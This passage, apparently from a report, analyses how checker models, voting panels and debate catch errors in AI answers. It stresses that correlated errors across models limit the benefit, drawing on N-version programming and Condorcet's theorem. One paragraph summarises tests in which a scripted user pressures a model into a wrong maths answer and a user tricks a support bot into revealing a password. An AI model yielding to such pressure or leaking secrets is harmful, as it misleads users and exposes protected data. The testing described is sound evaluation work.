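Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, measured how many errors reviewers noticed when they could not rewrite the text. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 short pieces in Korean (Python code, technical tutorials and scripts for talks) and planted five errors in each. Two reviews by Claude in new sessions together found 42.7% of the 150 errors, while one review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7%.

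GPT-5.4 may simply be the better reviewer, so that result is weaker evidence for mixing models than it looks. In that comparison, one review by GPT-5.4 found 64 errors, as many as Claude's two reviews combined. On the 29 pieces where Song could compare them, two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that could easily be chance. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller model, had no advantage over Claude despite coming from a different developer.

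Song's figures are also rough. An automatic matcher decided whether a reviewer had found a planted error, and nobody checked its decisions by hand. Claude's three sets of reviews found 56, 37 and 29 errors, and the 56.7% figure uses the best of them. Still, every mixed pair found more than any two Claude reviews. The worst mixed pair found 44.7% of the errors, slightly more than the best pair of Claude reviews.

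Most of the reviewers' findings matched no planted error. Some may have been real defects that Claude had introduced by accident, but others were false alarms of a kind that is more likely when the reviewer is a different model. In 136 cases, the reviewer appeared to object that a feature or tool did not exist, perhaps because it was missing from the reviewer's training data. In the benefits example, a checker that had learned an old 90-day rule might object when the assistant correctly gave the new 30-day limit.

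### Showing the user separate answers

Model Council, which Microsoft released alongside Critique, shows the user where two models disagree. It sends the same request to a GPT model and a Claude model, and each writes a full report. Another model reads both reports and writes a cover letter on where they agree, where they differ, and what each includes that the other lacks. According to Microsoft's instructions, the user keeps both reports as well as the cover letter. Like Critique, Council was available through Frontier, Microsoft's programme for early access to experimental features.

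Suppose an analyst asks how big a market is, and one report gives $2 billion and the other $5 billion. Critique might settle on one figure without mentioning the other. With Council, the analyst can open the sources and perhaps discover that one report counted only domestic sales. Microsoft's announcement gives test results for Critique but not for Council, so it is hard to know how often the cover letter omits a difference like this. A user who trusts the letter and skips the reports would be no better off than with a single answer, and might trust the result more.

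This arrangement suits people who have the time and background to investigate. It works less well for the benefits assistant, because a resident shown two different deadlines would still have to look up the rule. The tribunal in the Air Canada case saw no reason to expect customers to do that kind of checking.

### Voting and regenerating

A panel can also vote on whether a draft is good enough to release. In *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs* (Watts and Sokol, 2026), a generator writes a draft and n checkers judge it separately. If at least k approve, the system releases it. Otherwise the generator writes a new draft and the vote starts again. Watts and Sokol call this method repeated checking with regeneration.

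Let b be the share of drafts that are bad, and let a checker approve a good draft with probability g and a bad one with probability h. If all n checkers must approve, a good draft passes with probability gⁿ and a bad one with probability hⁿ. For other thresholds, one adds up the chances of getting exactly k approvals, exactly k + 1, and so on up to n. For good drafts this gives

P(good) = Σ C(n, i) gⁱ (1 − g)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, for i from k to n,

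where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i checkers out of n. P(bad) is the same with h in place of g. Rejected drafts never reach anyone, so the bad share of released answers is the bad drafts that pass divided by all drafts that pass:

b × P(bad) / [b × P(bad) + (1 − b) × P(good)].

Suppose 900 of 1,000 drafts are good, and each checker approves 95% of good drafts and 20% of bad ones. A single checker passes 855 good drafts and 20 bad ones, so 2.3% of the 875 released answers are bad. If three checkers must all approve, about 772 good drafts pass (900 × 0.95³) and 0.8 bad ones (100 × 0.2³), and the share of released answers that are bad falls to 0.10%.

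| Rule | Good drafts that pass | Bad drafts that pass | Bad share of released answers | Drafts per released answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checker | 100% | 100% | 10% | 1 |
| One checker | 95% | 20% | 2.3% | 1.14 |
| Two of three approve | 99.3% | 10.4% | 1.2% | 1.11 |
| All three approve | 85.7% | 0.8% | 0.10% | 1.29 |

The strictest rule in the table rejects 14% of good drafts. A system that simply blocked those drafts would leave the residents without an answer. Here the assistant writes a new draft instead, so a false alarm mostly adds time and computation. The system writes about 13 drafts and runs about 39 checks for every 10 answers it releases.

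The formula assumes that the checks are independent, meaning that one checker's approval of a bad draft doesn't make the next checker any more likely to approve it. If all three have the same blind spot, 0.10% is far too low.

New drafts also have to be independent of earlier ones. Suppose the 10% of bad drafts come from the 10% of questions that the assistant always gets wrong because its source is out of date. Each new draft then repeats the error, and the system keeps trying until a bad draft happens to get three approvals. With no limit on attempts, 10% of residents would still get a wrong answer, however strict the panel. With a limit of three drafts, only about 24 out of 10,000 questions would lead to a wrong answer, and about 1,000 would go to a caseworker, nearly all of them questions that the assistant could not answer correctly.

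Watts and Sokol tested the method on two narrow tasks, repeating the same prompts in each. In one, GPT-4o-mini solved a maths problem and a scripted user then insisted on a wrong answer. The model gave a wrong final answer in 62 of 100 trials. With six checkers, 15.6% of released answers were wrong, and each released answer cost 6.6 times as much as an unchecked one. In the other task, a user tried to trick a customer service bot into revealing a password. The bot revealed something in 11 of 50 trials, and checking reduced this to 3.2% of released answers. The panel rejected 137 drafts, one of them wrongly.

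The formula predicted 15.5% and 2.2% for the two tasks. Watts and Sokol state that four of the six checkers had to approve, but their measured approval rates produce those predictions only with a threshold of three. For the maths task, a threshold of four would give less than 4%. The results probably come from a more lenient panel than the one they describe.

The 3.2% in the password task was also higher than predicted, and one likely reason is that some bad drafts are more convincing than others. A second formula in the paper, which uses a separate approval rate for each sampled draft, predicted 4.2%. Watts and Sokol prove that the failure rate can keep falling exponentially as spending rises if the answer that checkers approve most often is safe. If that answer is bad, a stricter panel will eventually favour it. They estimate that failures could fall to one in a trillion for about 110 to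 160 times the cost of an unchecked answer. But they acknowledge that nobody can rule out a bad answer being the most convincing one when the number of possible answers is enormous, so the estimate is better read as a property of the formula than as a forecast.

### Does debate improve on a vote?

The checkers in that design never see each other's opinions. In a multi-agent debate, several models answer a question, read one another's answers and reasoning, and answer again. After a few rounds, the system usually takes a majority vote. Ideally, a model with a sound argument persuades the others. But a debate also produces many more answers than a single model does, and voting on several answers may be enough to explain any improvement.

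*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) separated the effect of voting from that of debate. Five copies of a model answered questions from seven benchmarks, and the study compared a vote on their initial answers with several forms of debate. Averaged over the benchmarks, a single copy of Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.1%, the best form of debate 73.8%, and the vote 76.9%. For Llama 3.1-8B, the figures were 62.0%, 69.9% and 72.4%. Debate scored higher than the vote on some individual benchmarks, such as common-sense questions with Qwen, but the vote took much less computation because it needed only the first round of answers.

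Choi and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation. They treat a model's belief as a tally of support for each possible answer, and the model adds every answer it reads to that tally. Suppose a model starts with a tally of 10, with 6 for the right answer, so that it answers correctly 60% of the time. It then reads five answers, including its own, from models with the same chance of being right. On average three are right and two are wrong, which brings its tally to 9 out of 15, still 60%. A particular debate may raise or lower the model's belief in the right answer, but the expected belief doesn't change, a property that makes the process a martingale. Voting does improve the odds: if there are two possible answers and the five models err independently, the majority is right about 68% of the time.

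The weakness of this model is that it counts answers but leaves out the reasons given for them. If correct arguments are more persuasive than incorrect ones, belief should drift towards the truth. Choi and colleagues improved debate by giving correct answers more influence over the updates, but in a live system the correct answers aren't known in advance.

Real models do seem to respond to reasons to some extent. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) reports more than 5,500 debates and comparison runs with 23 open models. Debate corrected more answers than it spoiled, but it was no more accurate than a vote over the same number of answers. On four benchmarks of arithmetic, school maths and general knowledge, a single answer was right 80.4% of the time on average. Three copies debating for three rounds reached 84.4%, and a vote over nine separate answers reached 84.8%.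 Nearly all of debate's benefit came from the first exchange, and the debates used 3.4 times as many tokens because each model read what the others had written.

Debate did not beat voting even when the debaters were different models. Ferreira and colleagues assembled 80 teams of three different models and compared each team's debate with a vote over nine answers from the same models. The debates averaged 88.4% and the votes 89.4%. They also found that long debates had overflowed the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once, a problem that might have affected other experiments. Fixing it turned an apparent 1.8-point deficit for debate into a tie with voting.

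Debate can also lower accuracy. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), copies of Ministral-3-8B that debated hard arithmetic problems were right 20.7% of the time, compared with 24.7% for a single answer and 48.3% for a model that revised its own work alone. Solitary revision also used less than half as many tokens as debate. This was the worst case in the study. Elsewhere, debate beat a single answer but generally did no better than solitary revision.

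Other results favour debate by small margins. *MADIAVE* (2025) tested GPT-4o on inferring product attributes that a listing implies but doesn't state. With ten calls to the model for each method, debate was right 87.9% of the time, a majority vote 86.7% and single answers 85.7%. Debate's lead over voting was largest, at 2.6 points, for household products, where the clues were harder to interpret. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) also reports that debate did slightly better than voting on average for open models, though many of debate's wins and losses cancelled out.

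The case for using debate to improve accuracy is therefore fairly weak, at least on questions with short, definite answers. Comparing methods at an equal number of calls also favors debate, because a call that includes everyone's previous arguments costs more than one that doesn't. A developer who can afford nine answers would usually do well to collect them separately and choose the most common one. This doesn't work for long reports, because no two will match, so a panel has to judge each one as acceptable or not. Debate may also help a human judge decide between two positions, but that use needs different tests.

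### When checking is easier than answering

A checker need not be better than the first-line system at answering questions if judging an answer is easier than producing one, as it often is for a long chain of reasoning. *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) explains this by comparing a solution to a path. The solver has to discover a sequence of steps from the question to the answer, while the checker only has to confirm that each step follows.

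*Hard2Verify* (2025) tested this on difficult, open-ended maths. Human annotators marked every step in solutions by three models, and each model then judged the steps in its own solutions. All three judged steps correctly more often than they had written correct ones. This is encouraging, but a model that writes 70% of its steps correctly could score 70% as a checker by approving everything. The result therefore shows that the models rejected more bad steps than good ones, which a checker could do while missing many errors.

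For many questions, there are no steps to check. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) points out that when a question has only one correct answer, anyone who can answer it can also check a given answer, by working out their own and comparing. Checking is then never much harder than answering. When many answers are acceptable, checking can be harder, because a writer needs to find only one of them, while a checker has to judge any answer submitted. The benefits assistant could explain a resident's right to appeal in hundreds of acceptable ways, and writing one of them may be easier than deciding whether a particular explanation leaves out something important.

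A model may be better at checking a plain fact than at recalling it, much as a person may recognise a name they can't recall. *The Future of Facts* (2026) describes experiments in which models learned invented facts. The models were better at checking a fact than at recalling it only when their exposure to it in training fell within a certain range. An earlier test on ordinary trivia found no gap, which the paper attributes to models having encountered those facts often enough to recall them as well as they recognised them. The paper also cites work on other kinds of task in which models were better at producing answers than at judging them.

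A city's deadline for reporting a new job may appear so rarely in training data that a model can neither recall nor recognise it. A second model, or a panel of nine, would then also be guessing unless the city gave it the current rule.

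## Why shared errors weaken a second check

The case for putting checkers between an AI and the public rests on the premise that a checker often fails on different cases from the first-line system. The arithmetic for tiers and panels relied on the stronger premise that the systems err independently. Real systems seldom do, and small departures from independence can change the results a great deal. For example, if nine models all lack the city's deadline, they may settle on the same wrong guess, such as a 90-day limit that is common elsewhere.

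### How often two checkers miss the same case

Suppose two checkers read the same false statements and each accepts or rejects every one. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, call it a false agreement when both accept a false statement, since neither objects and nothing draws attention to the mistake. The chance of this is

P(both accept) = p₁p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1 − p₁)) · √(p₂(1 − p₂)).

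Here p₁ and p₂ are the first and second checkers' miss rates, the share of false statements each accepts, and ρ (rho) is their error correlation. It is positive when the checkers tend to miss the same statements, negative when they tend to miss different ones, and 0 when a miss by one doesn't change the likelihood of a miss by the other.

The formula comes from the definition of correlation. Each checker gets a score of 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, so the product of the two scores is 1 only when both miss. If the misses are independent, that product averages p₁p₂. Any excess over p₁p₂ is the covariance, which equals the correlation times the two standard deviations. A score that is 1 with probability p has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)), which gives the second term.

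If two checkers each miss 10% of 10,000 false statements and their errors are uncorrelated, 100 statements pass both. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) reports an average correlation of 0.39 among nine AI judges. At that correlation, the share of statements that pass both rises by 0.39 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 3.51 percentage points, from 1% to 4.51%, which is 451 statements. The second checker then catches 549 of the 1,000 statements that the first one missed, whereas an uncorrelated checker would catch 900.

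The overlap cannot exceed the smaller of the two miss rates, because any statement both checkers miss is one the better checker misses. In this example the limit is 1,000 statements, and if the overlap reaches it, the second check catches nothing new. Gorbett and colleagues describe two checkers with miss rates of 10% and 5%. Their overlap is 0.5% if the errors are independent, but it could be ten times as high, at 5%, with no change in either checker's accuracy.

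Those are also the miss rates of the two tiers in the city's escalation example, which had 2,000 bad answers among 100,000. The table shows that example recalculated with a correlation of 0.39 for both misses and false alarms.

| Arrangement | Bad answers missed, independent | Bad answers missed, ρ = 0.39 | Good answers blocked, independent | Good answers blocked, ρ = 0.39 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
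| Both must object | 290 | 239 | 196 | 1,801 |
| Either can block | 10 | 61 | 11,564 | 9,959 |

Correlated errors weaken each rule most against the kind of error it was best at preventing. Misses rise sixfold when either tier can block an answer, and false alarms rise ninefold when both must object, nearly to the 1,960 that tier 2 would cause by itself. Correlation also slightly reduces misses when both must object, because tiers that overlook the same bad answers also catch the same ones. Li and Hai (2026) prove a similar result for larger panels in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*. As correlation rises, a panel that requires unanimous approval lets more bad cases through, and a panel that requires only one approval accepts fewer good ones.

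A low correlation helps little if the second checker misses many false statements. Suppose the city replaces its second checker with one that has a correlation of only 0.2 with the first but misses 20% of false statements. Then 440 of the 10,000 false statements pass both checkers, hardly fewer than the 451 before. Gorbett and colleagues make the general point that a more diverse checker may lose as much in accuracy as it gains in independence.

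### Why separately built systems fail together

Software engineers faced the problem of shared errors decades before language models, in N-version programming. Several teams write the same program separately, a computer runs all the versions on each input, and the system uses the majority's output. If each of three programs fails on one input in 1,000 and the failures are independent, two or more will fail on only about three inputs in a million.

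Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explained why separate development does not bring independent failures. They imagined the whole population of programs that programmers might write to a given specification. For each input x, let θ(x) be the share of those programs that fail on it, so that θ measures how hard the input is. If an engineer picks two programs at random, the chance that both fail on x is θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, this gives

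average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ.

The first part on the right is what independence predicts. The variance is extra, and it disappears only if every input is equally hard.

Suppose half the cases are easy and no build makes errors on them, while each build errs on 20% of the hard half. Each build then has an overall error rate of 10%, so if their errors were independent, two builds would fail together on 10% × 10% = 1% of cases. On the hard half, however, they fail together on 20% × 20% = 4% of cases, which is 2% of all cases. If one build fails, the case must be hard, so the other build's risk of failing is 20% rather than 10%. The correlation between their errors is 0.11, even though the two teams never communicated or shared code.

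This effect also occurs outside software. Eckhardt and Lee compare it to two coins that each land tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time overall, but both land tails on 26% of tosses, rather than the 25% expected if they were independent.

Some questions put to the benefits assistant are hard for almost any model, such as one about a rule that changed last week or one from a resident with two allowances and irregular babysitting income. Others, such as a question about a long-standing deadline, are easy. An assistant and a checker from different developers would therefore tend to fail on the same questions more often than their separate error rates suggest, even if the developers had used entirely different data.

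Eckhardt and Lee also calculated how much shared errors could weaken majority voting. In one hypothetical population, programs failed on an average of 2 inputs in 10,000, and no input caused more than 10% of them to fail. Getting the majority's failure rate below one in a billion would take 17 versions, compared with five if failures were independent. Inputs that cause more than half the population to fail are worse still, because the faulty programs outvote the correct ones. In another example, reliability peaked at seven versions and fell slightly as more were added. Eckhardt and Lee invented these failure distributions because nobody had yet measured real ones.

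### The Knight and Leveson experiment

By the mid-1980s, two separately written programs controlled the slats and flaps of the Airbus A310. Swedish railways also used a pair of programs for signalling around Gothenburg, and the lights turned red if the two disagreed. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, describe both systems and then test the assumption behind predictions of very high reliability, which is that separately written programs fail independently.

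Twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program from the same specification. The program had to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students were told not to discuss the project with one another, and they sent their questions by email so that nobody would accidentally give a hint in conversation. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. Knight and Leveson used a different set of tests for each program because a common set might have removed the same faults from all of them.

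The 27 programs then ran on a million more random tests, and Knight and Leveson compared the output with that of a well-tested reference program. A program failed a test if it crashed or if any of its 241 results differed from the reference. Six programs never failed, and the worst was right on 99% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the figure of about 126 expected from their individual failure rates if the failures were independent. Eight programs failed together on two of the tests.

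Some of the shared mistakes were easy to make. Four students compared the cosines of two angles when the specification called for comparing the angles. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but a computer's rounding makes their results differ in borderline cases. More than one student checked whether three points lay on a line by measuring the angle at one of them, but remembered only one of the two angles that would show it, 0 and 180 degrees. Shared teaching is an unlikely explanation, because every common fault that Knight and Leveson had analysed involved programs from both universities. The student with the most experience of real-time programming also made several of these mistakes.

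The result annoyed supporters of N-version programming. Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, one of the method's originators, and three former students argued that the experiment had used a "casual programming process" and a small problem, with too little testing. They pointed to their own study of six programs in six languages, in which identical faults were rare.

Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answered that the UCLA study had counted faults, whereas a voting system depends on whether programs fail on the same input. Two quite different faults can cause failures on the same input, so counting identical faults does not test independence. They also noted that their programs had failed less often than those in UCLA's earlier experiments. Their best evidence came from a NASA-led project at four universities, reported in *An experimental evaluation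 of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*. The project group, which included one of the critics, John Kelly, produced 20 programs by a method close to UCLA's and, according to the reply, also found that failures were not independent.

That settled the narrow question reasonably well but left open whether N-version programming was worth the money. In the original experiment, single programs failed on an average of 700 tests in a million, while majority votes of three programs failed on about 40. Voting therefore removed most failures, but if the failures had been independent, the votes would have failed only about once in a million tests. Knight and Leveson advised against relying on the method where lives were at stake if the reliability estimates assumed independence. They did not call it useless, but they complained that hardly anyone had compared it with putting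 the same effort into testing.

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, point out that experiments cannot establish that errors are independent in software that must almost never fail, and that the arguments for simply assuming it are weak. The same difficulty applies to an AI panel that is supposed to pass only one bad answer in a trillion, because nobody could label enough answers to check.

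Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI systems in place of students. They combined five coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 resulting programs passed the 200 acceptance tests. On a million further tests, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with an expected 115. Many programs had the same geometric mistake. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they calculated the circle that passes through all three, which is sometimes larger than the smallest circle that contains them. Changing the language or the coding tool did not reliably prevent shared failures. More than half of the pairs of faulty programs in different languages failed on exactly the same tests.

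Majority voting among three programs reduced the average number of failures from 387 for single programs to 131, which Ron and colleagues present as strong evidence that the method is useful. But much of the improvement comes from outvoting one very bad program, which failed 10,469 times. Without it, single programs average about 173 failures. Over two-thirds of the possible trios had no failures, but the worst failed on 419 tests. Voting is evidently much better at removing mistakes that only one program makes than mistakes that two programs share.

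### A blind spot in the three-checker vote

The panel described earlier released a draft only if all three checkers approved it. Each checker approved 95% of good drafts and 20% of bad ones. When their errors were independent, only 0.10% of the released answers were bad.

Suppose instead that 10 of every 100 bad drafts repeat an error from an outdated page that all the checkers consult, and that every checker always approves these 10. Each checker also approves one in nine of the other 90, or 10 more. It therefore still approves 20% of bad drafts, and testing it alone would give the same result as before. But together the three checkers now pass all 10 drafts with the shared error and 90 × (1/9)³ = 0.12 of the others. They also pass 772 of the 900 good drafts, so 10.12 of the 782 released answers, or 1.3%, are bad.

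| Checkers that must all approve | Bad share of released answers, independent errors | Bad share, with the blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| 2 | 0.49% | 1.35% |
| 3 | 0.10% | 1.30% |
| 6 | 0.001% | 1.49% |

Expanding the panel from three checkers to six makes the answers slightly worse, because the extra checkers reject more good drafts while the 10 blind-spot drafts pass as easily as before. The city would also pay for more checks and more new drafts. If it multiplied the checkers' 20% miss rates together, it would get a misleadingly low estimate of how many bad drafts pass.

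The correlation between checkers' misses does not fully describe the risk. In the blind-spot example, each checker misses 20% of bad drafts, and the correlation between any two checkers' misses is 0.44. Both figures would be the same if every checker had a five-in-nine chance of approving each of 36 of the 100 bad drafts and never approved the other 64. But six such checkers together would pass only about one bad draft in 100, compared with 10 in the blind-spot example. Eckhardt and Lee doubted for this reason that a single correlation figure could describe how programs fail together. To find a blind spot, the city has to run all its checkers on the same bad answers and look for those that every checker approves.

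### Condorcet's jury theorem

The belief that a large panel must be reliable usually rests, knowingly or not, on a 1785 theorem by the Marquis de Condorcet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* gives a modern statement of it. Suppose a group chooses between two answers by majority vote. If the voters are right or wrong independently of one another, and each has the same chance above one half of being right, then the majority's chance of being right rises toward certainty as the group grows through odd sizes. If each voter is right 60% of the time, the majority in a group of 101 is right about 98% of the time.

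Jurors who vote in secret and never speak to each other may still all believe the same lying witness, which makes their votes correlated. Similarly, AI checkers that run in separate conversations may make correlated errors if they consult the same page or learned from the same documents.

Sorting cases by their common causes can make the votes independent again, but it breaks the theorem's other condition, that each checker is more likely to be right than wrong. Once we know that the page is outdated, we learn nothing more about the next checker from one checker's mistake, but each checker is more likely to be wrong than right on those questions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a fundamental tension between independence and competence.

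Suppose the page is correct for 90% of questions and outdated for 10%, and that each checker is right 95% of the time when the page is correct and 20% of the time when it is outdated. One checker is right 87.5% of the time overall, and a majority vote of five is right 90.5% of the time. As the panel grows further, its accuracy falls back towards 90%, because the majority becomes almost always right when the page is correct and almost always wrong when it is outdated. *Odds Law* (2026) proves more generally that, as a panel grows, the error rate of its majority vote approaches the share of cases in which each voter is more likely to be wrong than right. If there are no such cases, correlation only slows the approach to certainty.

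Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) proved a more modest jury theorem, in which large groups are fallible but still better than small ones. It requires, roughly, that cases on which voters are right 80% of the time be at least as common as cases on which they are right 20% of the time, and likewise for 70% and 30%, and so on. Eckhardt and Lee had already found much the same condition for redundant software. The case of the outdated page violates this condition, which is why the panel of five did better than a panel of thousands.

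Unanimous agreement can also mislead. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) simulates panels of 14 advisers who are each right 70% of the time. If their errors are independent, all 14 are wrong on about 5 questions in 100 million. The simulation then gives the advisers correlated hidden scores, and each adviser's answer depends on whether its score falls above or below a cutoff. All 14 are wrong on 5 questions in 10,000 when the correlation between scores is 0.2, and on 150 in 10,000 when it is 0.5.

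Li and Hai use the same kind of model to study how many approvals a panel should require. They collected votes from 28 language models on whether to accept factual claims, solutions to maths problems, computer programs and answers that might repeat popular misconceptions. They estimated error rates and correlations from half the items and tested the voting rules on the other half, scoring each rule with a penalty for misses and false alarms. Simple majority voting had an average penalty of 60.25. Choosing the threshold according to the penalty for each kind of error, but assuming the models' errors were independent, reduced the average to 52.50. Accounting for correlation reduced it to 50.77. The correlations changed the chosen threshold in 41% of cases, but most of the improvement came from considering the penalties. For a city with a fixed panel, measuring correlation may do more to correct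 its expectations of how well the panel will perform than to improve its voting rule.

### The effective number of checkers

A simple formula converts a panel of correlated checkers into an equivalent number of independent ones. For k checkers with an average error correlation of ρ, the effective number is

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

*Odds Law* derives this by comparing how much the share of correct votes varies from case to case. If a single vote has variance σ², the share of correct votes among n independent voters has variance σ²/n. Among k correlated voters it is σ²(1 + (k − 1)ρ)/k, because every pair that tends to err together adds to the variation. Setting the two variances equal and solving for n gives the formula. As k grows, the effective number approaches a ceiling of 1/ρ.

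| Number of checkers | Effective number, ρ = 0 | Effective number, ρ = 0.1 | Effective number, ρ = 0.39 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.82 | 1.44 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.50 | 1.69 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.57 | 1.95 |
| 9 | 9 | 5.00 | 2.18 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.17 | 2.52 |
| Ceiling | none | 10 | 2.56 |

Even a correlation of 0.1 between checkers' errors makes 100 checkers only about as useful as nine independent ones. In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, Clemen and Winkler (1985) similarly found that, for numerical estimates such as several experts' forecasts of the same quantity, the upper limits on what dependent sources can contribute "tend to be remarkably low".

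The effective number measures how steady a panel's vote is, not how often the panel is right. In the blind-spot example, ρ is 0.44 and the ceiling is 2.25 checkers. If 2.25 independent checkers each had a 20% miss rate, they would pass about 2.7% of bad drafts (0.2 to the power of 2.25), but the real panel passes at least 10% however large it gets. The formula is therefore best used to judge whether another checker is worth adding, and is a poor guide to how many bad answers will reach the public.

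When checkers' errors are correlated, a second checker still helps, but each further checker of the same kind adds less. With a correlation of 0.39, going from one checker to two adds 0.44 to the effective number of checkers. Going from nine to ten adds 0.03 if the tenth resembles the others, but 0.44 if its errors are unrelated to theirs. The city would therefore do better to look for a different kind of checker than to buy another copy.

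## How often AI models make the same mistakes

Eckhardt and Lee explained why separately built systems tend to fail together, but the extent to which AI models do so has to be measured. Both how often two models are wrong on the same question and how often they give the same wrong answer matter. If the benefits assistant answers 90 days and a second model answers 60, and both are wrong, the city can still tell from the disagreement that at least one answer is wrong.

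### Shared wrong answers

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared more than 350 models, most of them on multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, it measured how often the two picked the same wrong option when both were wrong. On Stanford's Helm leaderboard, with 71 models and four options per question, the average was 60%. Random picks among the three wrong options would match 33% of the time. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options, the average was 42%, against 13% for random picks.

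Models can easily share more wrong answers than random picking would produce, because a good test includes wrong options that look right, and people fall for those too. But the overlap is large enough to matter. According to Gorbett and colleagues, two models gave the same wrong answer on 9.2% of all the Helm questions and 17.7% of those on Hugging Face.

More accurate models made more similar mistakes. On Helm, when two models were each one standard deviation more accurate than average, their mistakes matched about 13.5 percentage points more often than those of an average pair. Coming from the same company added only 2 points. On Hugging Face, the same advantage in accuracy added 5 points, a shared company nearly 7 and a shared architecture nearly 8.

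Kim and colleagues then used the best model from each company to mark the others, with its own answers as the answer key. These judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company, because the key contained the same mistakes. They also underrated more accurate models. The effect may be smaller in practice because a real checker, unlike these judges, can read the assistant's explanation and any source the city supplies.

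In one test that did not use multiple choice, 20 models rated how well 60 résumés suited 30 jobs, and the researchers rated 450 of the pairings. For a typical pair of models from different companies, the two models' differences from the researchers' ratings had a correlation of about 0.65. Suitability for a job is partly a matter of opinion, so the models may have shared a standard that differed from the researchers' rather than made the same mistakes.

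### When a panel beats its best member

Kohli's study tested nine AI judges from seven model families. The judges read 1,000 pairs of short texts and decided whether the first text implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and the most common label counted as correct. The judges' errors overlapped, so their nine votes were only as informative as 2.18 independent votes. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with about 94% if the errors had been independent.

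All nine judges were wrong on 51 pairs, and on 29 of those they chose the same wrong label. They were unanimous on 319 pairs and right on 90.9% of them. Independent judges would almost never have been wrong when unanimous. Unanimity was still informative, because the majority was right only 63.1% of the time when any judge dissented. Escalating every disagreement would have caught about 90% of the panel's errors, but it would have meant escalating 681 of the 1,000 pairs.

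Many of the items were ambiguous, so some of the judges' errors may have been defensible readings. At least 80% of the human labellers agreed on only 179 items. On those, the panel was worth 2.67 votes, still far fewer than nine.

Combining models worked better in a study of product listings at Amazon. Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026), in *SynthAVE*, created 21 judges by giving seven models three sets of instructions each. The judges read 12,726 artificial listings in four languages and decided whether the text supported a stated detail, contradicted it or left it open. For example, a listing that mentions a laptop stand's silver finish but not its weight leaves the weight open. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.36, so the 21 judges were worth only about 2.6 independent votes, but their majority was still more accurate than any single judge.

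Majority voting did less well on legal questions. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models without internet access on 305 multiple-choice questions. The majority answer was right 84.3% of the time, ten percentage points above the average model but six below the best, Gemini 3.1 Pro. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

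| Test | Judges or models | Independent votes | Majority correct | Best member correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli, main test | 9 | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Kohli, same task with other texts | 9 | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Kohli, choosing the likelier explanation | 9 | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| Kohli, choosing the better of two answers | 9 | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% |
| Scarinci and colleagues, product listings | 21 | 2.6 | 95.2% | 92.1% |
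| Manrique and colleagues, Colombian law | 15 | not reported | 84.3% | 90.5% |

A panel worth about two independent votes can do better or worse than its best member, depending on which errors its members share. Suppose three checkers each examine the same 100 answers, and the best errs on 8 while the other two err on 12 each. In one panel, all three err on the same 4 answers and share no other errors, so a majority vote is wrong on only 4. In another panel, the two weaker checkers share 9 errors, the best checker makes 2 of those, and no other errors overlap. The majority vote is then wrong on 9 answers, including 7 that the best checker got right. The average correlation between checkers' errors is between 0.31 and 0.32 in both panels, and both are worth a little over 1.8 independent votes.

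Scarinci and colleagues' answer key also favours the panel. The program that wrote each listing recorded an intended label. In 88.9% of cases, the panel's majority matched that label, which then became the reference without human review. An expert settled the rest and later audited 400 of the accepted labels, rejecting 12. At that rate, the key counts roughly 270 of the panel's errors as correct, and the panel's accuracy would be about 93% rather than 95%. The best judge's 92.1% would also change, and might rise, because the key counts a judge as wrong whenever it dissents from a mistaken majority. The panel's lead may therefore be smaller than the table suggests, or nonexistent.

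Even so, a panel can help a city that has not labelled its own cases, because the city has no answer key for finding the best single judge and could easily pick a poor one. In the Amazon study, single judges ranged from 76.3% to 92.1%, while even the worst panel of nine judges from three families reached 91.9%.

### The limits of multiple-choice tests and older models

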